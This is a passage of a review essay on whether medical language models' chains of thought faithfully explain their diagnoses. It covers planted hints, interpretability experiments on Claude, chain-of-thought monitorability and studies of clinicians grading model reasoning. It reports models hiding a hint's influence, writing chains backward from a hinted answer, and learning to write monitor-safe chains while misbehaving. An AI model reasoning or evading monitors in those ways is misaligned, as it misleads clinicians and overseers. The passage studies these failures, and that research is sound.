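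The effect of a cue can depend heavily on its source. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, a bare assertion raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it came from an authority such as a guideline, but by only 4 points when it came from the patient.

A recent similar case or an early working diagnosis can also mislead doctors. To imitate such influences, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, added one sentence to each of 1,273 MedQA questions. The sentence stated that the model had recently diagnosed a similar patient with the wrong disease, that most of its colleagues favoured a wrong answer, or that it had earlier been confident in a wrong answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 67.9% with the recent case and to 62.5% with the colleagues' opinion, but barely changed with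 the earlier confidence (72.5%).

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) looked for anchoring, the tendency to stick to a first impression, without planting a misleading cue. They had 32 models work through 20 blood cancer cases in three rounds, with more test results available each time. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were not fully correct, 212 (66%) were still not fully correct in the last round.

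That is weak evidence of anchoring, because the last round required a more precise diagnosis. Of the 307 diagnoses that started out correct, 156 (51%) also ended up not fully correct. The failure rate was only 15 points higher after a wrong start, and part of that gap must exist because some cases were harder and some models weaker throughout. A better test would give the same model the same case with different working diagnoses.

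### Instructions to resist the cue

If a warning makes a model ignore a misleading cue, an instruction about how to reason has changed the diagnosis. In the preprint *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024), Schmidgall and colleagues tried three kinds of help. The first was a warning written for each cue. The warning for the recent case was that "recent cases should not overshadow individual assessment". The second was a solved question containing the same kind of cue, with an answer that wrongly followed it. The third added another solved question, whose answer correctly ignored the cue. GPT-4 did nearly as well with one example as with two. The table compares the preprint's accuracies for the warning and for the two examples together.

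| Cue | GPT-4: no help | GPT-4: warning | GPT-4: two examples | GPT-3.5: no help | GPT-3.5: warning | GPT-3.5: two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | – | 75.7% | 49.7% | – | 50.7% |
| Colleagues' opinion | 62.5% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 23.9% | 29.4% | 33.2% |
| Recent case | 67.9% | 70.9% | 76.4% | 33.3% | 39.1% | 34.2% |
| Earlier confidence | 72.5% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 40.7% | 44.8% | 47.8% |

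With the warnings, GPT-4 regained more than half of the accuracy it had lost on the first two cues, and with the examples it regained nearly all of it. GPT-3.5 also improved, but its accuracy stayed far below normal when the prompt included the colleagues' opinion. The models had to reply with a single letter, so the warnings and examples changed answers without any written reasoning.

The gains may not reflect better judgement, because the planted cue always named a wrong option. A model could recover its accuracy by learning never to choose the option the cue names, and the example with the wrong answer practically teaches this. In a hospital, that rule would make the model reject good advice. A fair test would include cues that name the right answer and check whether the warning makes the model ignore those too.

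Each warning also described the one cue the model was about to see. A hospital would need a more general warning, like the instruction in *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (2026) to focus on clinical evidence and ignore writing style or background unless clinically relevant.

More reasoning may not by itself reduce the effect of a misleading cue. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study outside medicine, found no reduction in anchoring when models could reason at greater length. Asking them to restate the misleading number before answering lowered anchoring on all five test items, but the effect wasn't statistically significant and one model anchored more.

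### Trust, omission and missed mentions

Following a hint can be reasonable. A doctor who hears that the laboratory has confirmed a diagnosis will usually believe it, and a model has no obvious evidence that a user's hint is false. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, models followed correct hints at least 99% of the time, so a user whose hints were usually right would benefit. The rate at which models follow a bare hint therefore measures trust in the prompt more than poor medical judgement. But this doesn't justify leaving the hint out of the stated reasoning, since a doctor who relied on a laboratory result would be expected to record that in the notes.

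Leaving the cue out of a chain of thought is an omission, not a false statement. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a cue. Every explanation leaves something out, and a user who typed the cue already knows about it. But a colleague who later reads only the explanation doesn't know about it. If the model would have given a different diagnosis without the cue, an explanation based only on the patient's findings misrepresents why it gave this one.

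Some direct evidence also suggests that an unmentioned cue can shape the reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains in which R1-14B had followed a cue without mentioning it. They cut each chain at regular points, attached the first part to the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the chain when the cue was false evidence, and about 70% of the way through when it was an assertion.

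The model gave the wrong answer again even with the cue removed, so the text of the chain must have carried the cue's influence. The chains therefore affected the answer, though they did not mention the cue. This result covers selected chains from one small model. The difference in timing between the two cues is less certain, because there was no comparison with ordinary chains, where the answer may also be fixed late.

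Missed mentions of the planted cue are a smaller problem than they might seem. Afolabi and colleagues' program searched only for phrases containing "hint", so it would miss "as indicated, the answer is B". They found no such errors in their spot checks, but they describe their rates of mention as lower bounds. Linzmayer and Elhadad used GPT-4.1 to judge the meaning of the text, and it agreed with a human reader on 97 of 100 samples. By its count, about 84% of the GPT-5.4 responses that went along with the planted assertion still did not mention it.

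It is therefore poor evidence that a cue had no influence if the visible explanation doesn't mention it, at least when the cue is a bare assertion. The rates don't carry over to ordinary diagnosis, where nobody has planted a sentence and the influences may be harder to put into words. Even when an explanation leaves out one influence, the other reasons it gives may still have affected the answer.

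Steered answers were easier to detect from the chain of thought than from the visible response. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, look for answers that a cue had steered, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of normal answers. It detected 46% of the steered answers from gpt-oss-120b's chains, and 78% when it also had a description of the warning signs. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the description after studying the same data. From visible responses, it never detected more than 32%, so a hospital that sees only the response would miss at least two thirds of the steered answers with this method.

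## Measurements inside the model

A model could recognise Dressler syndrome from the vignette alone and then write a chain of thought to fit, or it could work out the diagnosis as it writes. The text could be the same either way. Editing the chain helps to distinguish the two, but if the answer stays the same after an edit, the model may have reached it in another way that the edit didn't block. Behaviour alone can't show which happened, because different computations can give the same answers on every case tested.

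Some researchers therefore study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes each token. The model is a stack of layers, each with one component that processes the information at a single token and another, called attention, that brings in information from earlier tokens. Researchers look for a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as a disease. Finding one doesn't show that the model uses it, because the activations may well record that a patient with appendicitis is male even if the diagnosis doesn't depend on his sex. So they suppress or strengthen the pattern while the model runs. If the answer changes in the expected way, the model was probably using the pattern.

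### A diagnosis the model didn't write down

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internal computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single artificial neuron is hard to interpret because it often takes part in several unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a word, a symptom or a disease. The researchers traced which features activated which others and drew the result as an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested its main predictions by suppressing features in Claude itself.

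Their simplest example is the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Features for Texas were active, although the prompt never mentions Texas. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude had used the state as an intermediate step without writing it down, though it also used a shortcut that skipped this step.

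The medical example has the same structure. A 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The prompt allows a question about only one other symptom and stops mid-sentence for Claude to complete. Claude's two most likely completions were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

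Features that normally respond to the word "preeclampsia" were active, although the prompt doesn't contain that word. Pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can cause this pain too, were also active. The preeclampsia features activated features for further signs of the disease, including the two that Claude was most likely to ask about.

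Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features and let Claude complete the sentence again. In the notation used for edits to the case, they compared

P(question | case) with P(question | case, preeclampsia features suppressed).

The features for signs of preeclampsia became inactive, and the most likely question changed to whether she had a decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This makes the interpretation much more convincing, because random damage to the model might also have changed the question but would be unlikely to produce one suited to the other diagnosis under consideration.

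A diagnostic step can therefore affect the model's answer without being written down. A reader who saw only "visual disturbances" would have no record of that step. Claude named preeclampsia in the rationale it wrote next, so in this case the explanation gave the main internal step correctly. But the quoted sentence of the rationale doesn't mention the gallbladder, or that the pregnancy counted for more than the blood pressure.

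In another of their cases, a 45-year-old man has been tired and short of breath for a month, and his ankles swell by evening. Claude suggested asking about chest pain, explaining that the answer would change how urgent the case was. Features for heart failure were active, with input from the swollen ankles and breathlessness. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, also pushed Claude towards chest pain, but hardly any of the listed symptoms fed into them. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had weighed how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis, or whether the danger of the coronary condition had influenced it. Claude's explanation is medically sensible, but it isn't known whether it reflects how Claude chose the question.

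These examples are too few and simple to show how often written reasoning matches the internal steps. Claude also wrote its rationale after the answer in each one, so none of them tests reasoning written before the answer. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose to publish successes. Even in those, the graphs capture a small part of the computation, and the substitute model uses Claude's attention patterns without explaining them.

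A failed suppression would also have been harder to interpret than this successful one. If the question had stayed the same, Claude might still have been using the preeclampsia features before they were suppressed, and another route might have produced the same question without them. Removing one clue from a case has the same problem when the remaining clues are enough for the diagnosis.

### A chain that runs backwards

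Barez and colleagues describe a case from the same research in which Claude wrote its reasoning before its answer. The prompt gave a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which then led to 4. Internally, it had worked backward from the hinted answer to the 0.8 needed to reach it.

The tests with planted cues had already shown that models often fail to acknowledge a hint. The internal measurement shows that the hint can produce the individual reasoning steps as well as the conclusion. A Bayesian chain of thought would have the same fault if the model chose the likelihood ratios to fit its diagnosis.

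### Reading the answer before the chain is finished

If a model settles on a diagnosis early, its activations might reveal the diagnosis before the chain does. The usual tool for checking this is a probe, a small program that learns to predict something from activations. A simple probe takes the activations h_t at token t and computes

P(final answer = a | h_t) = softmax(W h_t + b)_a,

where W and b are numbers learned from examples, and softmax turns the scores for the possible answers into probabilities that add up to 1. In the chest-pain case, researchers could apply a probe at the end of the vignette and again after each sentence of the chain, and see when "Dressler syndrome" first becomes predictable.

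*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) maps where five models store information about patients' ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. The techniques used include removing whole layers and activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. The resulting coarse maps show where in the model a disease is represented, but not when in a chain of thought the diagnosis becomes fixed.

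For diagnosis, the closest evidence on timing seems to come from the text itself, in Linzmayer and Elhadad's restarts of R1-14B's chains.

Outside medicine, Lindsey and colleagues found early commitment in rhyming poetry. Given a first line about a carrot that ends in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Suppressing these features at the line break and adding one for "green" changed the probabilities of the final words, while doing the same at other tokens had no effect. Claude also used the planned word to compose the rest of the line. The researchers found such plans in about half of the poems they examined. A model making a diagnosis could similarly settle on a disease at the end of the vignette and then choose sentences that lead up to it, although writing a couplet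 is very different from writing a page of clinical reasoning.

An accurate early probe would be evidence that the model has already reached its diagnosis, but the probe might be making the diagnosis itself. If the activations contain the scratching sound, the ST elevation and the recent heart attack, a probe trained on enough cases could learn that together these mean Dressler syndrome, even if the model hasn't yet combined them. A useful check is to test the probe only on cases the model eventually gets wrong. If it predicts the model's specific wrong diagnoses, it is more likely to be reading the model's own answer.

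A probe that reads activations at the end of the prompt cannot predict how the model's answers will differ between runs. Those activations are the same in every run on the same prompt, because randomness only enters when the model picks tokens. Suppose the model concludes Dressler syndrome in 70% of runs and aortic dissection in 30%. The probe must make the same prediction in every run, so it can predict the model's answer correctly at most 70% of the time on this case. If a probe halfway through the chain is right 95% of the time, the tokens written in between have probably helped to decide the answer.

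Even if a model's early state predicted its answer perfectly, that wouldn't prove that the later text has no effect. The early state may shape the chain, which may then produce the answer. The prediction would succeed because this sequence usually runs as expected, but changing the chain could still change the answer. The models that Bhowal and colleagues tested usually followed an edited chain, which is compatible with their early states already favouring one answer.

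Researchers would need two interventions to separate the two routes. In the first, they would suppress the early representation of Dressler syndrome but make the model keep its original chain. If the answer changed, the representation must have affected it without going through the text, which attention makes possible. In the second, they would leave the representation alone and replace the chain with an argument for aortic dissection. If both interventions changed the answer, the diagnosis would depend on both the early representation and the chain.

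### The case against chains as explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain an answer without separate verification. The chain would have to identify all the causally important factors, though not every computation, and describe correctly how those factors led to the answer. They think this is unlikely because of how language models work.

Their main reason is that a model computes many things in parallel, while a chain is one sequence of sentences. To divide 24 by 3, a model may recall the fact, recognise 24 from the multiplication table for 8 and do the division, all at the same time. A chain that describes long division reports at most one of these. Models also have redundant routes to an answer, so when researchers block one, another takes over. This is called the Hydra effect, and it could explain why deleting a written step so often leaves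 the answer unchanged.

The argument from parallel computation is weaker than it looks, because a sentence can report several causes that acted together, as in "the pregnancy and the blood pressure both suggest preeclampsia". Parallel computation makes omissions likely but not inevitable, and an explanation only has to include the important factors. Much of the evidence also comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. They also treat a step as causally irrelevant if deleting it has no effect, although the model may have used that step and also had another route to the same answer.

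Their most useful distinction is between more and less serious failures. A chain that justifies a hinted answer is misleading, because it describes a process that didn't produce the answer. Sometimes a model makes a mistake in its chain and silently corrects it, for example by giving the long side of a triangle as 16 and later using the right value, 13. That chain is partly useful, since the answer is right even though the written reasoning is wrong. When a model leaves out a shortcut it used, they call the chain "lossy, not false". The rationale for the preeclampsia question would belong in this last group, and would be much less dangerous for a doctor than a chain that justifies a referring colleague's wrong guess.

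### Informative without being complete

The best reply to Barez and colleagues, which they discuss themselves, is that the chain is part of the computation on hard problems. If a problem needs more successive steps than the model's layers can perform in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The chain must then contain information that the answer depends on, and a reader can learn from it even if it omits other influences on the answer.

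The reply probably applies to some diagnostic work, such as checking surgical records for complications, where general models did better when they wrote their reasons first. It applies much less to a textbook vignette, where the model may recognise the disease in one pass. Barez and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the faithfulness of chains separately for each task. A hospital following this suggestion would test chains on its own kinds of case before relying on them, which takes many runs per case.

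Even when a model needs to write text to solve a problem, the text may not need to be true. Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens let models solve problems they had failed before, particularly after suitable training. The dots in Wei and colleagues' arithmetic test gave no such benefit, so not every model can do this. Still, a gain in accuracy from a longer output doesn't prove that the model used the words as a reader understands them.

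Other researchers defend reading chains for the more modest purpose of catching misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, concedes that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed but recommends using chains alongside other safety methods. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring chains can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs. Linzmayer and Elhadad found a similar result when they tried to detect steered diagnoses.

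This is a good defence of monitoring, but explaining a diagnosis requires more. A monitor succeeds if the chain contains one revealing sentence, such as a remark that the referring doctor already suspects a clot. A doctor who wants to know why the model diagnosed a clot also needs to know how much that remark influenced the diagnosis compared with the scan, and the chain may misstate this or leave it out.

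Another objection is that people rationalise too, so it is unfair to hold models to a higher standard. Barez and colleagues answer that human experts face licensing and cross-examination against documents, that training can teach models to hide their objectives, and that researchers are free to inspect a model's activations but not a person's mind. The point about training is the strongest. They cite Baker and colleagues, who rewarded models during training for chains of thought that looked harmless to a monitor. The models learned to write such chains while still misbehaving. Current tools cannot yet inspect activations as well as the third point implies.

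### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Stronger models can do more without a chain. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, measures how well models solve problems without a chain and how well they can control what a chain contains. The ability to solve problems without a chain improved as the base model's perplexity fell. The base model is the model before the later training that turns it into an assistant, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts a text of N tokens:

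perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(t_k | t_1, …, t_{k−1}) ).

A model that gave every actual token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. One plausible reason for the link is that people often leave out their reasoning. A discharge summary may go straight from the findings to the diagnosis, so to predict the next word well, a model has to make the inference without seeing it written out.

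Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gives looped transformers as an example and mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is one. A looped transformer passes each token through the same layers several times, so it can take more steps before it has to write anything, which weakens the argument that hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning.

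OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain. It calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. The two abilities are even weaker proxies for whether a chain explains the model's answer. A model that can diagnose preeclampsia without a chain may still rely on the chain when it writes one. But as models become more capable, readers can no longer assume that a model needed its chain to reach a diagnosis, starting with the cases it finds easy.

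Anthropic reports the same trend. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Internal measurements would be the obvious substitute, but they cannot yet fully explain how a model reaches an answer. Lindsey describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-term aim of fully explaining models towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team. Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons even in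 very large models. Researchers would still have to trace how those neurons combine to produce a particular diagnosis.

The newer tools give only partial readings of a model's activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, and finds that they can serve as intermediate steps in reasoning the model doesn't write out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the activations encoded a belief that the model was being tested, but the output didn't mention it. It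 also revealed user traits, such as gender, that the model had inferred from context.

A hospital could in principle use such a tool to find out whether a model had represented a patient's background that its chain never mentions, but it would still have to show that this information affected the diagnosis. The tool's descriptions, like chains, may also be untrue, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

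Another approach is to train models to write more informative chains. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that rewards a chain for its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much the chain reduces uncertainty about that output. This training made chains more consistent with the outputs and more relevant to the final answers, including in models whose chains nobody had deliberately degraded. But a chain written to justify a diagnosis the model had already chosen would also predict that diagnosis almost perfectly. Testing whether the training makes medical chains more faithful would require repeating the suppression experiment before and after it, and checking whether a diagnosis like the unwritten preeclampsia now appears in the chain whenever the answer depends on it.

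## Studies of clinicians reading and grading the reasoning

A chain of thought can help a doctor decide whether to trust a diagnosis even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached that diagnosis. A model that chose the right diagnosis before writing any reasons can still argue for it without making anything up, because the patient's findings support it. To defend a wrong diagnosis, the model may have to misstate a finding or a medical fact, which a careful reader could notice. But the model may also argue so well for a wrong diagnosis that the reader accepts it.

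### Errors in the reasoning as a warning

Two internists in the study by Savage and colleagues reviewed the first 100 chains of thought that GPT-4 wrote under the differential diagnosis prompt. They found false logic or inaccurate statements in 65% of the chains that ended in a wrong diagnosis and in 18% of those that ended in the correct one.

A reader needs the reverse figure, which is how often the diagnosis is wrong when the chain contains an error. That also depends on how often the model is wrong in the first place. GPT-4 got 78% of the examination questions right with this prompt, so 1,000 answers would divide up like this:

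| | Error in the chain | No error in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis (220) | 143 | 77 |
| Correct diagnosis (780) | 140 | 640 |

A diagnosis with an error in its chain would be wrong about half the time (143 of 283), compared with about 11% of the time (77 of 717) for one whose chain has no error. This difference is useful to someone who starts from a 22% risk of a wrong diagnosis. Still, about a third of the wrong diagnoses would come with chains in which the reader found no mistake.

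A chain without errors would be much less reassuring on harder cases. GPT-4 got only 34% of the NEJM cases right with this prompt. If the same reasoning error rates of 65% and 18% applied there, a diagnosis with an apparently sound chain would still be wrong about 45% of the time.

These calculations assume that the rates in the graded sample hold generally, but the sample was small. The published figures are consistent with 17 wrong answers, 11 of which had errors in the chain, so the 95% interval around the 65% is roughly 41% to 83%. The figures for the correct answers also contradict each other. Savage and colleagues report an average of 0.11 errors per chain, but if 18% of the chains had at least one error, the average can't be below 0.18. If the true share is 11% or less, a diagnosis whose chain contains an error would be wrong at least 62% of the time, which is more often than the table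 suggests.

The two graders did not see the question, the official answer or the mark given to the model's answer. However, both had helped to mark answers in the main experiment, so they may have remembered some of them. An experienced internist can also often tell from the findings repeated in a chain of thought that the diagnosis doesn't fit, and then look for the mistake. In that case, the warning that the answer is wrong comes partly from the reader's own diagnosis.

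Savage and colleagues hid the question from the graders to imitate a doctor who judges a case without examining the patient. But a doctor would normally have the patient's record, and a grader who can't see the question can't notice a finding that the model invented or left out. Such a grader would probably have accepted GPT-4's remark that the woman who had hiked in Mississippi "has not improved" with her inhaler. Graders with the record might find more errors in the reasoning for both right and wrong answers, so it is unclear whether those errors would become a more reliable warning of a wrong answer.

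### Radiologists who read GPT-4's explanations

Noticing an error while diagnosing a patient is harder than finding one when asked to look for it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases from the NEJM's Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses without being given answer options.

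Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no help from a language model, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format. The prompt for the standard format was "Diagnose the patient." The CoT prompt added "and explain step-by-step", and the differential prompt asked GPT-4 to list and explain several diagnoses.

| | No support | Standard | Differential | CoT |
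|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | – | 75% | 65% (first choice), 80% (any of five) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no support, in points | – | +5.0 (−1.8 to +11.8) | +2.5 (−4.0 to +9.0) | +12.2 (+5.3 to +19.2) |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | – | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

The CoT group also scored 7.2 points higher than the standard group (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than the differential group (3.2 to 16.3). These results look like good evidence that step-by-step explanations help doctors.

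The standard output often contained an explanation too. It averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for CoT. In one case, a woman who has been blind in one eye for years has a mass behind it and tumours in her liver. The standard output gave a three-sentence explanation of why this suggests a cancer that began in the eye. The experiment therefore compared long explanations with short ones at least as much as it compared explanations with bare diagnoses.

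A bigger problem is that GPT-4's own accuracy differed between the formats. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases with the CoT prompt and 15 with the standard one, and its first choice in the differential lists was right in only 13. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times out of ten, so each extra correct case could raise a group's accuracy by up to 4.5 points. Even if the explanations did not improve the readers' judgement, one extra case could account for more than half of the 7.2-point difference between CoT and the standard format, and three could account for all of the 9.7-point difference between CoT and the differential lists.

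Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways, with conflicting results. After they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the CoT group's odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times those of the standard group. They then kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were equally correct or incorrect in every format. Accuracy in these cases was 94.0% with CoT, 95.8% with differential lists, 89.6% with the standard output and 77.6% without support, and CoT no longer had a significant advantage.

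The percentages in the second check fit a set of eight cases. GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them, since the groups that saw its output scored so highly. Spitzer and colleagues rightly point out that the check leaves out the cases in which GPT-4's help made a larger difference, and it can't show that CoT explanations are useless. But the evidence for these explanations comes mostly from cases in which GPT-4's output also differed in correctness. A better experiment would show every group the same diagnoses and change only the explanation.

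When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, 30.4% of answers from radiologists who read chain-of-thought (CoT) explanations followed GPT-4, compared with 30.6% from those who read the standard format. This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' view that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The difference was clearer when the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained errors, with CoT readers accepting the diagnosis 94.0% of the time and standard readers 81.2%. The longer explanations may have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct diagnoses, even when the argument was flawed.

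GPT-4's reasoning on the eye case has such a flaw. It reaches the correct diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye that has spread, but one step is headed "Pathological Confirmation". Surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue, but the case includes no laboratory result.

Readers of the differential lists followed wrong advice far more often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases makes people less likely to think of other diseases. They also describe the lists as lacking explicit reasoning, although in the eye case GPT-4 gives a reason for or against each disease. The comparison is uncertain because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. The correct disease was second on the list in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, so those mistakes may have been unusually tempting.

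The radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, which suggests that doctors can't easily tell which kind of explanation improves their diagnoses. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups.

### Comparing chains with physicians' reasoning

Grading chains by hand is slow, so some researchers compare them automatically with reasoning that physicians have already written. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, took 14,489 cases from published case reports and had a language model list the reasons that each report's authors gave for their diagnosis. On 897 test cases, a language model then checked which of those reasons appeared in the chain. The score, called reasoning recall, is the average over all cases of

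(physicians' reasons that appear in the chain) / (all the physicians' reasons).

DeepSeek-R1 had a recall of 64.2%, the highest of the models without extra training. Most of the missing reasons were alternative diagnoses or findings that rule out a common disease. For example, one model diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever in a patient with adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness. Its reasoning left out the physicians' argument that the rash was salmon-coloured and got worse when the fever rose.

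Recall is the share of the physicians' reasons that a model's chain mentions, with no deduction for bad reasons. This favors longer chains, and models that wrote more did tend to have higher recall (r = 0.79). In one example, a model trained on the case reports had perfect recall because it mentioned all three of the physicians' reasons. But its chain ruled out rejection of a transplanted liver because the level of the anti-rejection drug was low, although a low level would make rejection more likely.

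Models with higher recall also made more correct diagnoses (r = 0.71), although the reported p-value implies that this correlation was calculated from only eight models. The scoring method produces part of this correlation. Each model had ten attempts at a case, and Wu and colleagues scored a reasoning chain from a correct attempt if there was one. More accurate models therefore had more chains scored from correct attempts, and a chain that argues for the right disease is more likely to contain the physicians' reasons for it.

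In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues had two general practitioners score five models' answers to 180 vignettes in English and French. Each answer could earn up to 15 points for its reasoning and 3 for its diagnosis. Four of the models scored slightly lower in French, by 0.4 to 0.9 points out of 18. For every model, answers with better reasoning scores tended to have better diagnosis scores, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.75.

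The two physicians agreed fairly well about the diagnoses (a kappa of 0.61) but much less about the reasoning. Their agreement on whether an answer considered suitable alternatives was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.12). Agreement on total scores averaged 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was lowest for o3, partly because most of its answers got full or nearly full marks, which left little variation for the physicians to agree on.

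Bazoge and colleagues asked for the diagnosis first and the reasoning second. Models that don't reason before answering, such as BioMistral-7B, would therefore normally have written their reasoning too late to affect the diagnosis. Yet BioMistral's English answers had the highest correlation between reasoning and diagnosis scores, 0.75, so the two scores can be closely related even if the diagnosis doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

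### Does a high correlation rule out pattern matching?

That result counts against a claim in a much larger study, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on the records and scans of patients at a public hospital in South Africa. Pairs of specialists wrote a reference diagnosis and their reasoning for 300 cases. Three language models scored each answer's diagnosis and reasoning from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the specialists' versions.

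The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues conclude from this that the models can't simply be matching cases to diseases without reasoning about them.

A model could produce the same correlation between correct diagnoses and high reasoning scores by matching each case to a disease and then writing a standard argument for that disease, using whatever findings fit. The argument would resemble the specialists' reasoning if the disease was right, but if the disease was wrong, it would support a diagnosis they rejected and receive a low reasoning score.

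Diagnosis and argument scores could be highly correlated even if the model wrote every argument after choosing its answer. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 diagnoses right, each scored 5, and 40 wrong, each scored 1. Half of its arguments for the right diagnoses score 4 and half score 5, while those for the wrong diagnoses are split evenly between 1 and 2. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is then 0.88.

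The scoring may also have raised the correlation. The same three models judged both the diagnosis and the reasoning, so a wrong diagnosis could have lowered their rating of the reasoning. They also lacked the patient's record, so they couldn't check whether the findings cited in the reasoning were real.

Even specialists who had the record could grade generously. In one stroke case, the specialists explained that a brain scan showed no bleeding, which made a blocked artery the most likely cause. The model's argument didn't include this result, only that the scan "would help rule out haemorrhage", but the specialists still gave the reasoning 5 out of 5.

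In the same study, Bassett and colleagues at first accidentally supplied the radiology reports as images too small to read, then repeated the test with readable ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 2.90 to 3.28, and most of the other models they compared also improved, while Claude Opus 4.1 stayed about the same. The improvement suggests that most of the models' answers depended on the content of the reports, which the correlation could not establish. It doesn't show whether the models used their written reasoning.

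### Physicians and laypeople as readers

Patients also read these explanations and are less able than clinicians to find mistakes in them. Afolabi and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer 30 questions from a forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

The physicians saw clear differences between the models, rating GPT-5 best for accuracy, completeness and advice on urgency, and judging its answers the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three models about equally for ease of understanding, trustworthiness and how easy the advice was to act on. They found GPT-5's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them as more accurate and complete.

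The physicians could judge only medical quality and plausibility, although Afolabi and colleagues describe the ratings as assessments of faithfulness. There were also few laypeople, with an average age of about 25, so other patients might respond differently. Still, if laypeople can't tell better medical answers from worse ones, an explanation does little to protect them from a wrong diagnosis.

### When the model is wrong

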